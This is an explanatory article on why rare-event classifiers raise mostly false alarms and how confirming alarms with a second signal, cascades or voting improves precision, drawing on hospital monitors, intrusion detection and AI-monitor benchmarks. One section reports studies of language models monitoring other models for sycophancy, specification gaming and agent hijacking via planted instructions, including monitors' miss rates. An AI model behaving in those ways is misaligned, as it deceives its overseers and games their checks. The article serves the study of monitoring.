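# Cross-checking a classifier's alarms against a second signal

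## False alarms, missed alarms and why rare events make most alarms false

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. A learned classifier gets its sorting rule from training examples instead of from a person. Hospitals, network operators and AI companies use classifiers to watch for rare, dangerous events, such as a lethal heart rhythm in an intensive-care patient, a break-in on a computer network, or a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) doing something its operator has forbidden. When the dangerous cases are rare enough, most alarms are false, even if the classifier gets 99% of cases right. One remedy is to check each alarm against a second signal, which may come from another sensor, record or model, or from a person, and to act only if the second signal also indicates danger.

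### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

A learned classifier usually outputs a score for each case, a number that is higher the more the case resembles the dangerous examples in the training data. The operator picks a threshold, and every case that scores at or above it raises an alarm. The operator can change the threshold in a moment, so the same trained model can produce many alarms or few. The primary classifier is the one that scores every case and raises the first alarm.

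A dangerous case that raises an alarm is a true alarm, and one that does not is a miss. A harmless case that raises an alarm is a false alarm. A harmless case that raises no alarm is a correct silence, which is by far the most common outcome in any system that watches for rare events.

Four proportions describe how such a system performs:

- Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that raise an alarm. Machine-learning papers also call it recall or the true-positive rate.
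- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are true.
- The base rate is the share of all cases that are dangerous.

Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate each depend on only one kind of case, so a tester can measure them on any collection with enough cases of that kind. Precision depends on both kinds, so it changes whenever the base rate changes, even if the classifier and its threshold stay the same.

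Medical authors often use "false alarm rate" to mean the share of alarms that are false, which is one minus the precision. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) lists 88.8% under the heading "False Positive Rate" and gives a "false alarm rate" of 67% for alarms of asystole, the absence of a heartbeat. Both figures are shares of alarms, so a reader who took the 88.8% for a false-alarm rate in the sense used here would conclude that the monitors sounded during almost nine in ten harmless moments, which is far from true.

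### The base-rate calculation

Suppose a primary classifier with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01 screens 1,000,000 cases, of which 100 are dangerous. The cases then divide as follows.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 95 true alarms | 5 misses | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 false alarms | 989,901 correct silences | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

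The classifier is right in 99% of cases. Yet only 95 of its 10,094 alarms are true, a precision of 0.94%, or roughly one true alarm in 106. (Overall accuracy is a poor guide in any case: a classifier that never raised an alarm would be right 99.99% of the time.)

Bayes' rule, the theorem that turns the probability of an alarm given danger into the probability of danger given an alarm, yields the same figure without counting cases. Write D for "dangerous" and A for "alarm":

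P(D | A) = P(D) × P(A | D) / [P(D) × P(A | D) + P(not D) × P(A | not D)]

The left side is the precision. On the right, P(D) is the base rate, P(A | D) the sensitivity and P(A | not D) the false-alarm rate. With the numbers of the example:

P(D | A) = 0.0001 × 0.95 / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.01) = 0.000095 / 0.010094 ≈ 0.0094

The alarm is strong evidence of danger because it is 95 times as likely in a dangerous case as in a harmless one (0.95 divided by 0.01). This number, called the likelihood ratio, is the factor by which an alarm multiplies the odds of danger. But those odds start at 1 to 9,999, so an alarm raises them only to about 1 to 105.

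By the same formula, any large improvement in precision has to come from a lower false-alarm rate. Perfect sensitivity would raise precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%, while a tenfold cut in the false-alarm rate, with sensitivity unchanged, would raise it to 8.7%.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about programs that look for break-ins on computer networks. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of judging a positive result by the accuracy of the test alone. Axelsson gave the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy. A person who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. He then imagined a small site with a few dozen users, whose machines write a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, give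 a base rate of 20 in a million. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be true. Axelsson compared these requirements with published tests of real detectors and found that several had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, though a few came close to meeting the requirements.

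He admitted that his inputs were largely guesses, since figures on real attempted intrusions were hard to get. Different guesses would change the required false-alarm rate but not remove the requirement, because with a sensitive detector, about half the alarms are false when the false-alarm rate equals the base rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) contains an example from online moderation, where a language model labels posts that may break a platform's rules. If one post in a thousand breaks them, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand makes roughly half of the detections false. In the million-case example, about half the alarms would be false at a false-alarm rate of about 0.0001, a hundredth of the actual rate.

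Most alarms can be false even when the danger is not very rare. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of programs that monitor AI agents, gives an example with a base rate of 8%, an estimate of the malicious share of requests that people send to deployed language models. Out of 100 requests, a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate would flag about seven of the eight malicious ones and nine of the 92 innocent ones, for a precision of 44%.

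Published test results seldom show this, because testers fill their test sets with dangerous cases. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as mail clients and payment services. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in something a tool returns. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples in the test sets that also included harmless cases. The researchers also trained their own detectors and calculated the precision at lower base rates. One, a simple statistical model, caught 77% of attacks and raised alarms on 19% of harmless sessions. It would raise 12.2 false alarms for every true one if 2% of sessions contained attacks, and its precision would fall to 0.4% if only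 0.1% did.

The false-alarm rate in the formula is an average over whatever harmless cases the tester included. In their data, the same detector raised alarms on 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but on 39% of "hard negatives", harmless cases that are difficult to tell from attacks. Its precision at a 2% base rate ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on the mix of the two. Similarly, when experts in the moderation study reviewed the language model's false detections, the posts were typically borderline and rarely plainly innocent. A single false-alarm rate, such as the 0.01 in the running example, therefore holds only for a stated population of harmless cases.

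### What raising the threshold costs

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this tradeoff, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis, sensitivity on the vertical axis, and each point corresponding to one threshold. Both rates are zero when the threshold is so high that nothing raises an alarm, and one when it is so low that everything does. Between these extremes, a useful classifier's curve stays above the straight diagonal, which represents raising alarms at random.

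The area under the curve is a common measure of a classifier's quality. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because the area doesn't depend on the base rate, it is convenient for comparing classifiers across test sets, but a classifier with a high area can still raise mostly false alarms. The detector that Abbasi and colleagues found to raise 12 false alarms for each true one has an area of 0.879.

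The simplest model of the scores, the equal-variance normal model, illustrates how steep the trade-off can be. In this model, the scores of harmless cases follow a bell-shaped normal distribution, and those of dangerous cases follow a second one of the same width, shifted upwards. A false-alarm rate of 0.01 puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the centre of the harmless scores, and a sensitivity of 0.95 puts it 1.64 standard deviations below the centre of the dangerous ones. The two centres are therefore 3.97 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an area under the curve of 0.9975. This is an excellent classifier by ordinary standards. Raising its threshold has the following effect on the million cases.

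| False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| 0.001 | 0.81 | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 0.0002 | 0.67 | 67 | 200 | 25% |
| 0.00005 | 0.53 | 53 | 50 | 52% |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.0002, the operator has 267 alarms to deal with instead of 10,094, and a quarter of them are true. But the classifier misses 33 dangerous cases instead of five. Lowering the false-alarm rate further, until half the alarms are true, means missing nearly half the dangerous cases. These figures assume that scores follow two bell curves, which real scores rarely do. Results at such extreme settings depend on the shape of the far tails, so an actual classifier may do better or worse than this.

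A second signal that cancels 98 of every 100 false alarms lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.0002, the same rate as the higher threshold. It keeps more true alarms than the higher threshold does if it cancels fewer than 28 of the 95.

### The trade-off in language-model monitors

AI developers now use language models to monitor other language models, and the tension between misses and false alarms is easy to see there. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as monitors. Each monitor read a task and another model's answer, then judged whether the answer contained misbehaviour. The 3,010 answers came in pairs, one misbehaving and one benign for the same task. Some of the misbehaviour was open, such as insecure code or help with a harmful request. Some was sycophantic, with the model bending its reasoning towards a wrong answer hinted at in the question. The rest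 was specification gaming, in which a model exploits loopholes in how its work is graded.

The miss rate, the share of misbehaviour that escaped detection, ranged from below 0.1 for the best monitors to about 0.7 for the worst. Across the 22 models, miss rate and false-alarm rate had a correlation of −0.54, so monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, for instance, had low miss rates and moderately raised false-alarm rates, while two Llama 3.1 models flagged many benign answers. The correlation reflects differences in strictness between models rather than changes to one model's threshold, because each model gave yes-or-no verdicts and so contributed only one point. The correlation is also only moderate. Many monitors had higher rates of both errors than some other monitor, and replacing them with a better model would reduce both. Most of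 the models were inexpensive, and stronger models have since replaced several of them.

The wording of the request affected the balance between missed and false alarms, somewhat as a threshold does elsewhere. When Yang and colleagues required the monitor to quote evidence for its verdict, it missed fewer open safety violations, but false alarms rose sharply. The requirement did little to reduce the high rate of missed sycophantic answers, perhaps because these often contain no single incriminating passage to quote.

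Extra training mostly replaced some errors with others. The team trained a small monitor model, Qwen3-4B, on examples of insecure code, and its miss rate on that kind of misbehaviour dropped from 0.59 to 0.00, with a false-alarm rate of 0.03. But the same monitor missed 86% of cases of specification gaming in code. Training on sycophantic answers gave low miss rates almost everywhere but false-alarm rates between 0.64 and 0.93.

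Half of the benchmark's answers are misbehaviour, so its figures have to be converted before they apply to rare events. The insecure-code monitor, with no misses and a false-alarm rate of 0.03, would raise 100 true and 29,997 false alarms on the million cases, so about one alarm in 300 would be true. *PreAct-Bench* did a similar conversion for a harder task, in which the monitor sees only the innocent-looking early steps of a plan and must predict whether it will end in an unethical act. At a base rate of 8%, Gemma3-27B missed 14% of the unethical plans, but only 35% of its alarms were true. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31%. None of the seven models compared had both a miss rate of 25% or less and precision above 70%, a standard that *PreAct-Bench* itself calls lenient. GPT-5.4's actual false-alarm rate may not be zero, because a benchmark of 1,000 plans is too small to distinguish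 zero from 0.001. At a base rate of one in 10,000, a rate of 0.001 would make more than nine in ten of its alarms false.

### What false alarms do to the people who answer them

False alarms matter partly because answering them takes time and attention. Hospitals have the longest experience with this problem, and the arithmetic is the same whether an alarm comes from a learned model or a fixed limit on heart rate. Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive-care units at the University of California, San Francisco, during March 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients that month. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day.

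Four nurse researchers then judged 12,671 alarms for six serious heart rhythms against the stored recordings. They found 11,251 false and 1,405 true, and could not decide on 15. In a random sample of 300 alarms, each judged by a pair of the nurses, the pairs agreed on 95%. Overall, 88.8% of the alarms were false, but the share varied by type. It was 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping, and 97% for ventricular bradycardia, an abnormally slow rhythm. Because the team examined only the alarms and not the periods between them, the study gives a precision of about 11% but not the sensitivity or the false-alarm rate.

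One patient, whose heart signal was weak in most of the recording channels, accounted for 45% of the judged alarms, so the 88.8% does not describe a typical bedside either. Arora, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring*, report similar imbalances elsewhere, including a study in which 2% of patients produced 77% of the false rhythm alarms. Even true alarms do not always require action. Drew and colleagues counted 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, after excluding one patient whose implanted device was stopping each episode. Only 12 of those episodes lasted 30 seconds or longer, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. In the studies that Arora and colleagues reviewed, between 5% and 13% of intensive-care alarms required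 action.

Clinicians who hear these alarms all day stop reacting to them, which is called alarm fatigue. Some silence alarms from the central station without looking at the patient, or switch them off permanently. In 2010, a patient at an American hospital died of a cardiac arrest after a series of low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. The body that accredits American hospitals made alarm safety a national goal in 2014.

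Experiments can show how people respond to unreliable alarms in general. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had 138 students work on a demanding manual task while cockpit alarms went off. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About nine in ten students responded to roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be true. The remaining tenth responded to all of them or none.

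Axelsson drew a bleaker conclusion from studies of power stations, mills and ships, where most operators seemed to lose all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. (He calls this a 50% "false alarm rate", but the same article defines that term as the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm, so the confusion also occurs outside medicine.) He also thought that having few alarms in total would not help much. An officer who receives three alarms a day, two of them false, has time to investigate each one but may still learn to ignore them all.

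No student in the experiment faced alarms as unreliable as those in the million-case example, where fewer than one in a hundred is true, so any extrapolation is rough. But if the people answering those 10,094 alarms responded to a share of them equal to the precision, and could not tell true alarms from false ones, they would respond to about 95 alarms, including on average only about one of the 95 real dangers.

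## Rules for combining a classifier's alarm with a second signal

If people stop answering alarms because most are false, the operator has to cancel false alarms before anyone hears them. A combination rule uses the outputs of the primary classifier and the second signal to decide whether to raise an alarm in each case. The outputs may be yes-or-no verdicts or scores. Two verdicts can form four pairs, and a rule assigns "alarm" or "silence" to each pair, so 16 rules are possible, though very few are useful.

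### Confirmation: both signals must indicate danger

Under a confirmation rule, an alarm stands only if both signals indicate danger. Keep A for an alarm from the primary classifier and D for a dangerous case, and write B for "the second signal indicates danger". Then

P(A and B | D) = P(A | D) × P(B | A and D)

The last factor is the share of true alarms that the second signal confirms. Now suppose that the signals are conditionally independent: among cases of the same true kind, knowing one signal's verdict tells nothing about the other's. The condition A then drops out of the last factor, which becomes P(B | D), the second signal's own sensitivity. The same step works for harmless cases. Three results follow:

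- The combined sensitivity is the product of the two sensitivities.
- The combined false-alarm rate is the product of the two false-alarm rates.
- The combined likelihood ratio is the product of the two likelihood ratios, because it is the combined sensitivity divided by the combined false-alarm rate.

In the running example, add a second signal that keeps 90% of the primary classifier's 95 true alarms and passes 2% of its 9,999 false ones. It leaves 85.5 true alarms and 200 false ones, on average, so precision rises from 0.94% to 30%. Sensitivity falls to 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. If the second signal has the same two rates on the cases that raised no alarm, the million cases divide like this:

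| Primary classifier | Second signal | Dangerous cases | Harmless cases | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Danger | 85.5 | 200 | 4,275 |
| Alarm | No danger | 9.5 | 9,799 | 9.7 |
| Silent | Danger | 4.5 | 19,798 | 2.3 |
| Silent | No danger | 0.5 | 970,103 | 0.005 |

Calculating with odds gives the same answer. Agreement from the second signal has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.02 = 45, and multiplying it by the primary classifier's ratio of 95 gives 4,275. Prior odds of 1 to 9,999 become 4,275 to 9,999, a probability of 30%.

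Requiring a second signal keeps more true alarms than raising the threshold, which kept only 67 with the same 200 false ones, because the second signal adds information that the classifier's score doesn't contain. However, it also raises misses from 5 to 14.5, and each further check loses more true alarms. A third signal as good as the second would leave 77 true alarms and 4 false ones, for a precision of 95%.

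The figures of 85.5 and 200 don't require the two signals to be independent if a tester measured the 90% and 2% rates on the primary classifier's alarms. Independence matters if the rates come from separate tests of the second signal on ordinary cases, because signals that make mistakes on the same cases will confirm each other's false alarms.

Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, work through a less extreme case in which 5% of automated attacks on a language model succeed. A crude text matcher flags 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures, so about one flag in seven is correct (a precision of 0.14). Requiring a second judge, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, to agree raises precision to 0.57. By the same multiplication, the share of successful attacks that go unreported rises from 10% to 23.5%.

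Confirmation from a weak second signal can also do harm. In the running example, a second signal with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3 leaves 57 true and 3,000 false alarms. In the normal model, raising the primary classifier's threshold until it produces 3,000 false alarms would keep 89 true ones, so the operator would do better without the second signal. *Hybrid Fusion for Biometrics Combining Score level and Decision level Fusion*, which deals with systems that recognise people by their bodily features, warns of the same risk when two classifiers differ greatly in quality. It describes setting both thresholds jointly as a remedy.

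### Alarm if either signal indicates danger

The opposite rule raises an alarm if at least one signal indicates danger. A dangerous case now escapes only if both signals miss it, and a harmless case stays quiet only if both leave it alone. Under conditional independence:

combined sensitivity = 1 − (1 − first sensitivity) × (1 − second sensitivity)

combined false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − first rate) × (1 − second rate)

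In the running example, the detection rate is 0.995 and the false alarm rate is 0.0298. The system catches 99.5 of the 100 dangers and raises 29,797 false alarms, so about one alarm in 300 is true.

Doctors call the either-one rule "believe the positive" and the confirmation rule "believe the negative". Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, compared the two for pairs of independent tests that are better than chance. They found that confirmation always gives higher precision, whatever the base rate, and that the either-one rule always gives more trustworthy negative results. They recommend confirmation for rare diseases, because most errors are then false positives, and the either-one rule for common ones.

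The choice of rule depends on more than rarity, because a miss is usually worse than a false alarm. Based on the table, acting on the alarms that the second signal contradicts would catch 9.5 more dangerous cases but add 9,799 false alarms, or about 1,030 for each danger caught. Acting on cases that only the second signal flags would add about 4,400 for each. Confirmation is therefore the best of these rules if a miss is between about 2 and 1,030 times as bad as a false alarm. Above 1,030, the operator should act on every alarm from the primary classifier, and above 4,400, on a warning from either signal. The higher ratios are plausible if the danger is a death and a false alarm takes one minute of a nurse's time.

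### Cascades, and what the first stage misses

In a cascade, the second check sees only the cases that the first has flagged. When it requires both verdicts, a cascade gives the same answers as a confirmation rule that consults both signals every time, because a case that the first check has cleared can no longer become an alarm. What changes is the amount of work. Böttcher and colleagues give the expected number of checks for N cases:

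N × [1 + base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate]

Sensitivity and false-alarm rate here refer to the first check. The running example needs 1,010,094 checks instead of 2,000,000, and only 10,094 of them involve the second signal. An operator can therefore use a second check that would be far too slow or expensive to run on everything, such as a laboratory test or a person's judgement.

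A cascade's sensitivity can never exceed that of its first stage. The primary classifier raises no alarm for five of the 100 dangerous cases, so they never reach the second check. Even a second check that confirmed every true alarm and cancelled every false one would leave sensitivity at 0.95. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) explain in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* that an insensitive first medical test makes the whole sequence insensitive, however sensitive the next test is, because the patients it wrongly clears never take the next one.

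The operator can recover some of the lost sensitivity by lowering the first stage's threshold and using the second stage to filter out the extra false alarms. On the normal model's curve, this can raise the primary classifier's sensitivity from 0.95 to 0.99 while raising its false-alarm rate from 0.01 to 0.05. The classifier then raises 99 true and 49,995 false alarms. If the second signal again keeps 90% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones, 89.1 true and 1,000 false alarms remain.

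| Arrangement | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Second checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary classifier alone, usual threshold | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% | 0 |
| Primary classifier alone, higher threshold | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% | 0 |
| Cascade, usual first threshold | 85.5 | 200 | 30% | 10,094 |
| Cascade, lower first threshold | 89.1 | 1,000 | 8.2% | 50,094 |

With 1,000 false alarms, the cascade catches eight more dangers than the primary classifier does alone. But it catches just 3.6 more than the stricter cascade, and it raises 800 more false alarms and requires 40,000 more checks, or about 11,000 checks for each extra danger caught. That might be worthwhile if the checks are automatic and cheap, but probably not if a person has to do them.

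Another design sends only the doubtful cases to the second check. Fanshawe and colleagues describe a medical rule called "believe the extreme", which accepts a clearly positive or clearly negative first result and gives the second test only to patients whose first result is indeterminate. This saves effort on the obvious cases, but when the danger is rare, it doesn't catch false alarms with high scores, because those never reach the second test.

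### The order of the checks

If two checks have fixed thresholds and both must agree, swapping their order changes neither the combined sensitivity nor the combined false-alarm rate, but it can greatly change the cost. Suppose the primary classifier costs a hundredth of a cent per case and the second check costs a dollar. Running the classifier first costs $100 for the million cases, plus $10,094 to run the second check on the cases it flags. Running the second check first costs $1,000,000, plus about $2 to run the classifier on the 20,088 cases it flags.

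In general, the total cost is lower when the check with the lower ratio of cost per case to share of cases cleared goes first. When danger is rare, any decent check clears nearly all cases (here 99% and 98%), so the cheaper check should nearly always go first.

Medicine usually gives everyone a highly sensitive test, then gives those who test positive a highly specific one. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on neglected tropical diseases, describes this as the standard sequence, best known from HIV testing. Because few people need the second test, it can be slower and more expensive. With fixed tests, either order catches the same number of patients, because the product of the two sensitivities is the same. Putting the sensitive test first still makes sense because sensitive screening tests tend to be cheaper, and because a doctor can always add tests for people who are still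 under suspicion, but not for people already sent home.

The alternative, parallel testing, gives every test to every patient at once. It takes more tests but less time, and Böttcher and colleagues note that it may be preferable when each result takes hours or days to arrive. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities tried most of the possible arrangements in surveys of who had been infected. A survey in Norrbotten, Sweden, used two antibody tests in series and required both to be positive. One in Slovenia also required two positive results but used the tests in parallel. A study in three South African communities counted a person as infected if either of two parallel tests was positive, and a survey in Santiago, Chile, applied the same rule to four parallel tests.

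The Swedish survey shows what confirmation costs when the aim is to count cases. Of the participants, 1.9% tested positive on both tests. After correcting for the errors of the combined tests, Böttcher and colleagues put the true figure at 2.5%, which means that the double requirement had missed about a quarter of the infected. (With only 425 participants both figures are uncertain, and the correction assumes that the tests err independently.)

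Engineers also use "serial" for networks in which every sensor observes every case and passes its decision to the next. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) reviews such networks. Later sensors don't have fewer cases to examine, but the last one can raise an alarm that the earlier ones missed. The second sensor has two thresholds, and the first sensor's decision determines which one applies. With two sensors, the best serial design is at least as good as the best parallel design, in which both sensors report to a central unit, but with very many sensors the parallel design is better. Putting the better sensor last, where the final decision is made, is not always best, and Viswanathan and Varshney knew of no general rule for the order. Delays also add up along the chain, and one broken link can badly degrade the result.

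### Voting among three or more detectors

When two signals disagree, the confirmation rule raises no alarm, while the either-one rule raises one. Adding a third signal lets the system decide by majority. More generally, a system that uses k-of-n voting raises an alarm if at least k of its n detectors indicate danger. The confirmation rule sets k to n, and the either-one rule sets k to 1.

*Automatic Generation of RAMS Analyses from Model-based Functional Descriptions* (Kaukewitsch, Papist and colleagues, 2020) models a fire alarm with three identical infrared detectors wired to one controller, and compares two ways of programming the controller. Under "safe logic", the controller raises the alarm unless all three detectors report no fire. A fire then goes unnoticed only if all three miss it at the same time, but a false report or a detected internal fault in any one of them sets off the alarm.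 Under two-out-of-three voting, the system misses a fire only if two detectors miss it, and gives a false alarm only if two fail.

Their analysis lists which failures lead to which error and gives no probabilities. If each detector has a sensitivity p and errs independently of the others, the sensitivity of two-out-of-three voting is 3p² − 2p³, and the same formula turns individual false-alarm rates into a combined one. For detectors with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02, watching the usual million cases, the results are:

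| Alarm if danger is indicated by | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single detector, used alone | 0.900 | 0.02 | 90 | 19,998 | 0.45% |
| At least one of three | 0.999 | 0.059 | 99.9 | 58,802 | 0.17% |
| At least two of three | 0.972 | 0.0012 | 97.2 | 1,184 | 7.6% |
| All three | 0.729 | 0.000008 | 72.9 | 8 | 90% |

Two-out-of-three voting reduces both missed dangers and false alarms whenever each detector catches more than half of the dangers and raises alarms on fewer than half of the harmless cases. Neither confirmation nor the either-one rule can reduce both. However, voting requires either that all three detectors check every case, or that two do and the third checks the cases where they disagree.

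### Weighing verdicts by their reliability

Voting counts every detector equally. Viswanathan and Varshney report that some k-of-n rule is optimal when the detectors are identical and independent, but it need not be when they differ. Böttcher and colleagues searched all 256 possible rules for the best ways to combine three COVID-19 antigen tests. The tests had sensitivities of 75%, 68% and 69% and specificities (one minus the false-alarm rate) of 99.7%, 99.0% and 100%. Apart from the two trivial rules that call everyone healthy or everyone infected, four rules were on the frontier, and simple majority voting was not one of them. One of the four called a person infected if the third test was positive or the other two both were, which in effect gave the third test two votes. It caught 84.6% of infections with a false-alarm rate of 0.003%. This result depends heavily on the third test's measured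 specificity of exactly 100%, but the data were also consistent with 98%.

Chair and Varshney published the general solution for independent verdicts in 1986. Each verdict adds a weight to a running total, and the system raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. The weights are

log (sensitivity / false-alarm rate), if the detector indicates danger

log ((1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false-alarm rate)), if it does not

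These are the logarithms of the two verdicts' likelihood ratios, so adding them is the same as multiplying the ratios. The total starts at the logarithm of the prior odds, which is −9.21 in the running example, using natural logarithms. The primary classifier adds 4.55 if it raises an alarm and subtracts 2.99 if it doesn't. The second signal adds 3.81 if it indicates danger and subtracts 2.28 if it doesn't. When both indicate danger, the total is −0.85, which corresponds to a probability of 30%.

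If a miss were no worse than a false alarm, the threshold would be zero and this system would never raise an alarm, because a case is more likely harmless than dangerous even when both signals flag it. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to −2.30, the negative natural logarithm of ten, and two agreeing signals are enough to raise an alarm.

*Heart Rate Variability and Respiration Signal as Diagnostic Tools* (2016) used these weights to combine several algorithms that look for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in newborns. Calculating the weights requires known error rates for each detector, the base rate, and the harm done by each type of error. When the base rate and the harm can't be quantified, *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) recommends setting an acceptable false-alarm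 rate and choosing the threshold that meets it. The error rates must also account for errors in transmitting the verdicts. Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks*, give formulas for a connection that sometimes garbles a report. By those formulas, a connection that flips one verdict in a hundred would reduce the likelihood ratio of the second signal's warning from 45 to 30. If the verdicts are correlated, the simple sum no longer holds, and the weights need the correction terms in *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992).

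### The best possible rule, and what yes-or-no verdicts lose

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, when the false-alarm rate may not exceed a given limit, no rule has a higher sensitivity than one that raises an alarm whenever the likelihood ratio of everything observed exceeds a cutoff. This result is called the Neyman-Pearson lemma. With several signals, the rule uses the joint likelihood ratio of all their reports.

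The limit works like a budget. Deciding to raise an alarm on some combination of reports uses up part of the permitted false-alarm rate, namely the probability of that combination in harmless cases. It gains sensitivity equal to the combination's probability in dangerous cases. The likelihood ratio is the gain per unit spent, so the best plan is to take the combinations in order, starting with the highest ratio, until the budget runs out. (If the last one would exceed it, the rule raises an alarm on a random fraction of those cases.)

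Of the four pairs of verdicts in the running example, this procedure first takes the one in which both signals indicate danger, at 4,275. The alarms that only the primary classifier raises come next, at 9.7, followed by those from the second signal alone, at 2.3. Stopping after one step gives the confirmation rule, after two the primary classifier alone, and after three the either-one rule. In *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers*, Barreno, Cárdenas and Tygar proved that confirmation and the either-one rule are always among the optimal rules for independent classifiers that are better than chance. The proof takes each classifier's yes-or-no output as given, so the rules are optimal only among those that use nothing but the verdicts. The result therefore doesn't contradict the example of the weak second signal, where the operator could choose a different threshold for the primary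 classifier's score.

A verdict doesn't show how far the score was from the threshold. In the normal model, an alarm from the primary classifier has a likelihood ratio of 95 on average, but a score exactly at the threshold has a ratio of only 3.9, and a score one standard deviation higher has a ratio of about 205. A rule that uses only the verdicts treats these two scores alike. It will cancel an alarm with a very high score because the second signal was just below its own threshold, and it will confirm an alarm when both scores barely passed.

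A rule that works on the scores avoids this. Suppose the second signal also produces a score that follows the equal-variance normal model. A sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02 then put its two centres 3.34 standard deviations apart, compared with 3.97 for the primary classifier. If the scores are conditionally independent, the logarithm of the joint likelihood ratio is a weighted sum:

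3.97 × primary score + 3.34 × second score − a constant

Each score is in standard deviations above the centre of the harmless cases. With the threshold on the sum of the two scores set to allow 200 false alarms, the system catches 95 of the 100 dangers, while the confirmation rule catches 85.5 with the same number of false alarms. Under the sum rule, the second signal removes 98% of the false alarms with almost no loss of sensitivity. Like all results from the normal model, this figure depends on the tails of the two curves, and real scores could show a smaller gain.

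Engineers have long known about this loss. Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987), in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, found that if each sensor adds a few bits about the quality of its verdict, the result comes close to what a central unit could achieve with the full data. Abdelkader and colleagues describe the same compromise in today's wireless networks, where sensors send one bit to save power and bandwidth, a full score for accuracy, or a coarse score of a few bits. There is less reason to discard the scores inside a single computer. Makarenko (2016), in *Deep Learning Algorithms for Signal Recognition*, describes a system that uses 50 kilometres of optical fibre to detect leaks, digging and drilling along a pipeline. Three neural networks classify each stretch of signal. Makarenko rejected two-out-of-three voting because it discards the networks' probabilities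 too early, and proposed either averaging the probabilities or taking the most confident network's answer. A second classifier then receives the probabilities, and can also use a second fibre sensor and other monitoring systems.

A cascade with a loose first stage keeps nearly all of the weighted sum's benefit without requiring both scores for all million cases. The primary classifier passes on every case above its lower threshold, which has a sensitivity of 0.99, and the system computes the weighted sum only for those 50,094 cases. The first stage misses only one dangerous case in 100, so the cascade still catches at least 94 dangers and raises no more than 200 false alarms. With yes-or-no verdicts, the same 50,094 checks gave 89 true alarms and 1,000 false ones.

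## When two signals err independently and when they err together

The value of a confirmation rule depends on how often the second signal is wrong when the first is wrong. Testing the second signal separately measures this rate only if the two signals are conditionally independent. In the running example, suppose the second signal still flags 2% of all harmless cases, but these include half of the primary classifier's false alarms. About 5,000 false alarms then pass the check, and precision falls from 30% to 1.7%. Agreement from the second signal has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.50 = 1.8 instead of 45, so it less than doubles the odds of danger.

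| Share of the primary classifier's false alarms that the second signal passes | False alarms left | Precision | Correlation among harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 200 | 30% | 0 |
| 4% | 400 | 18% | 0.014 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 7.9% | 0.057 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1.7% | 0.34 |
| 100% | 9,999 | 0.85% | 0.70 |

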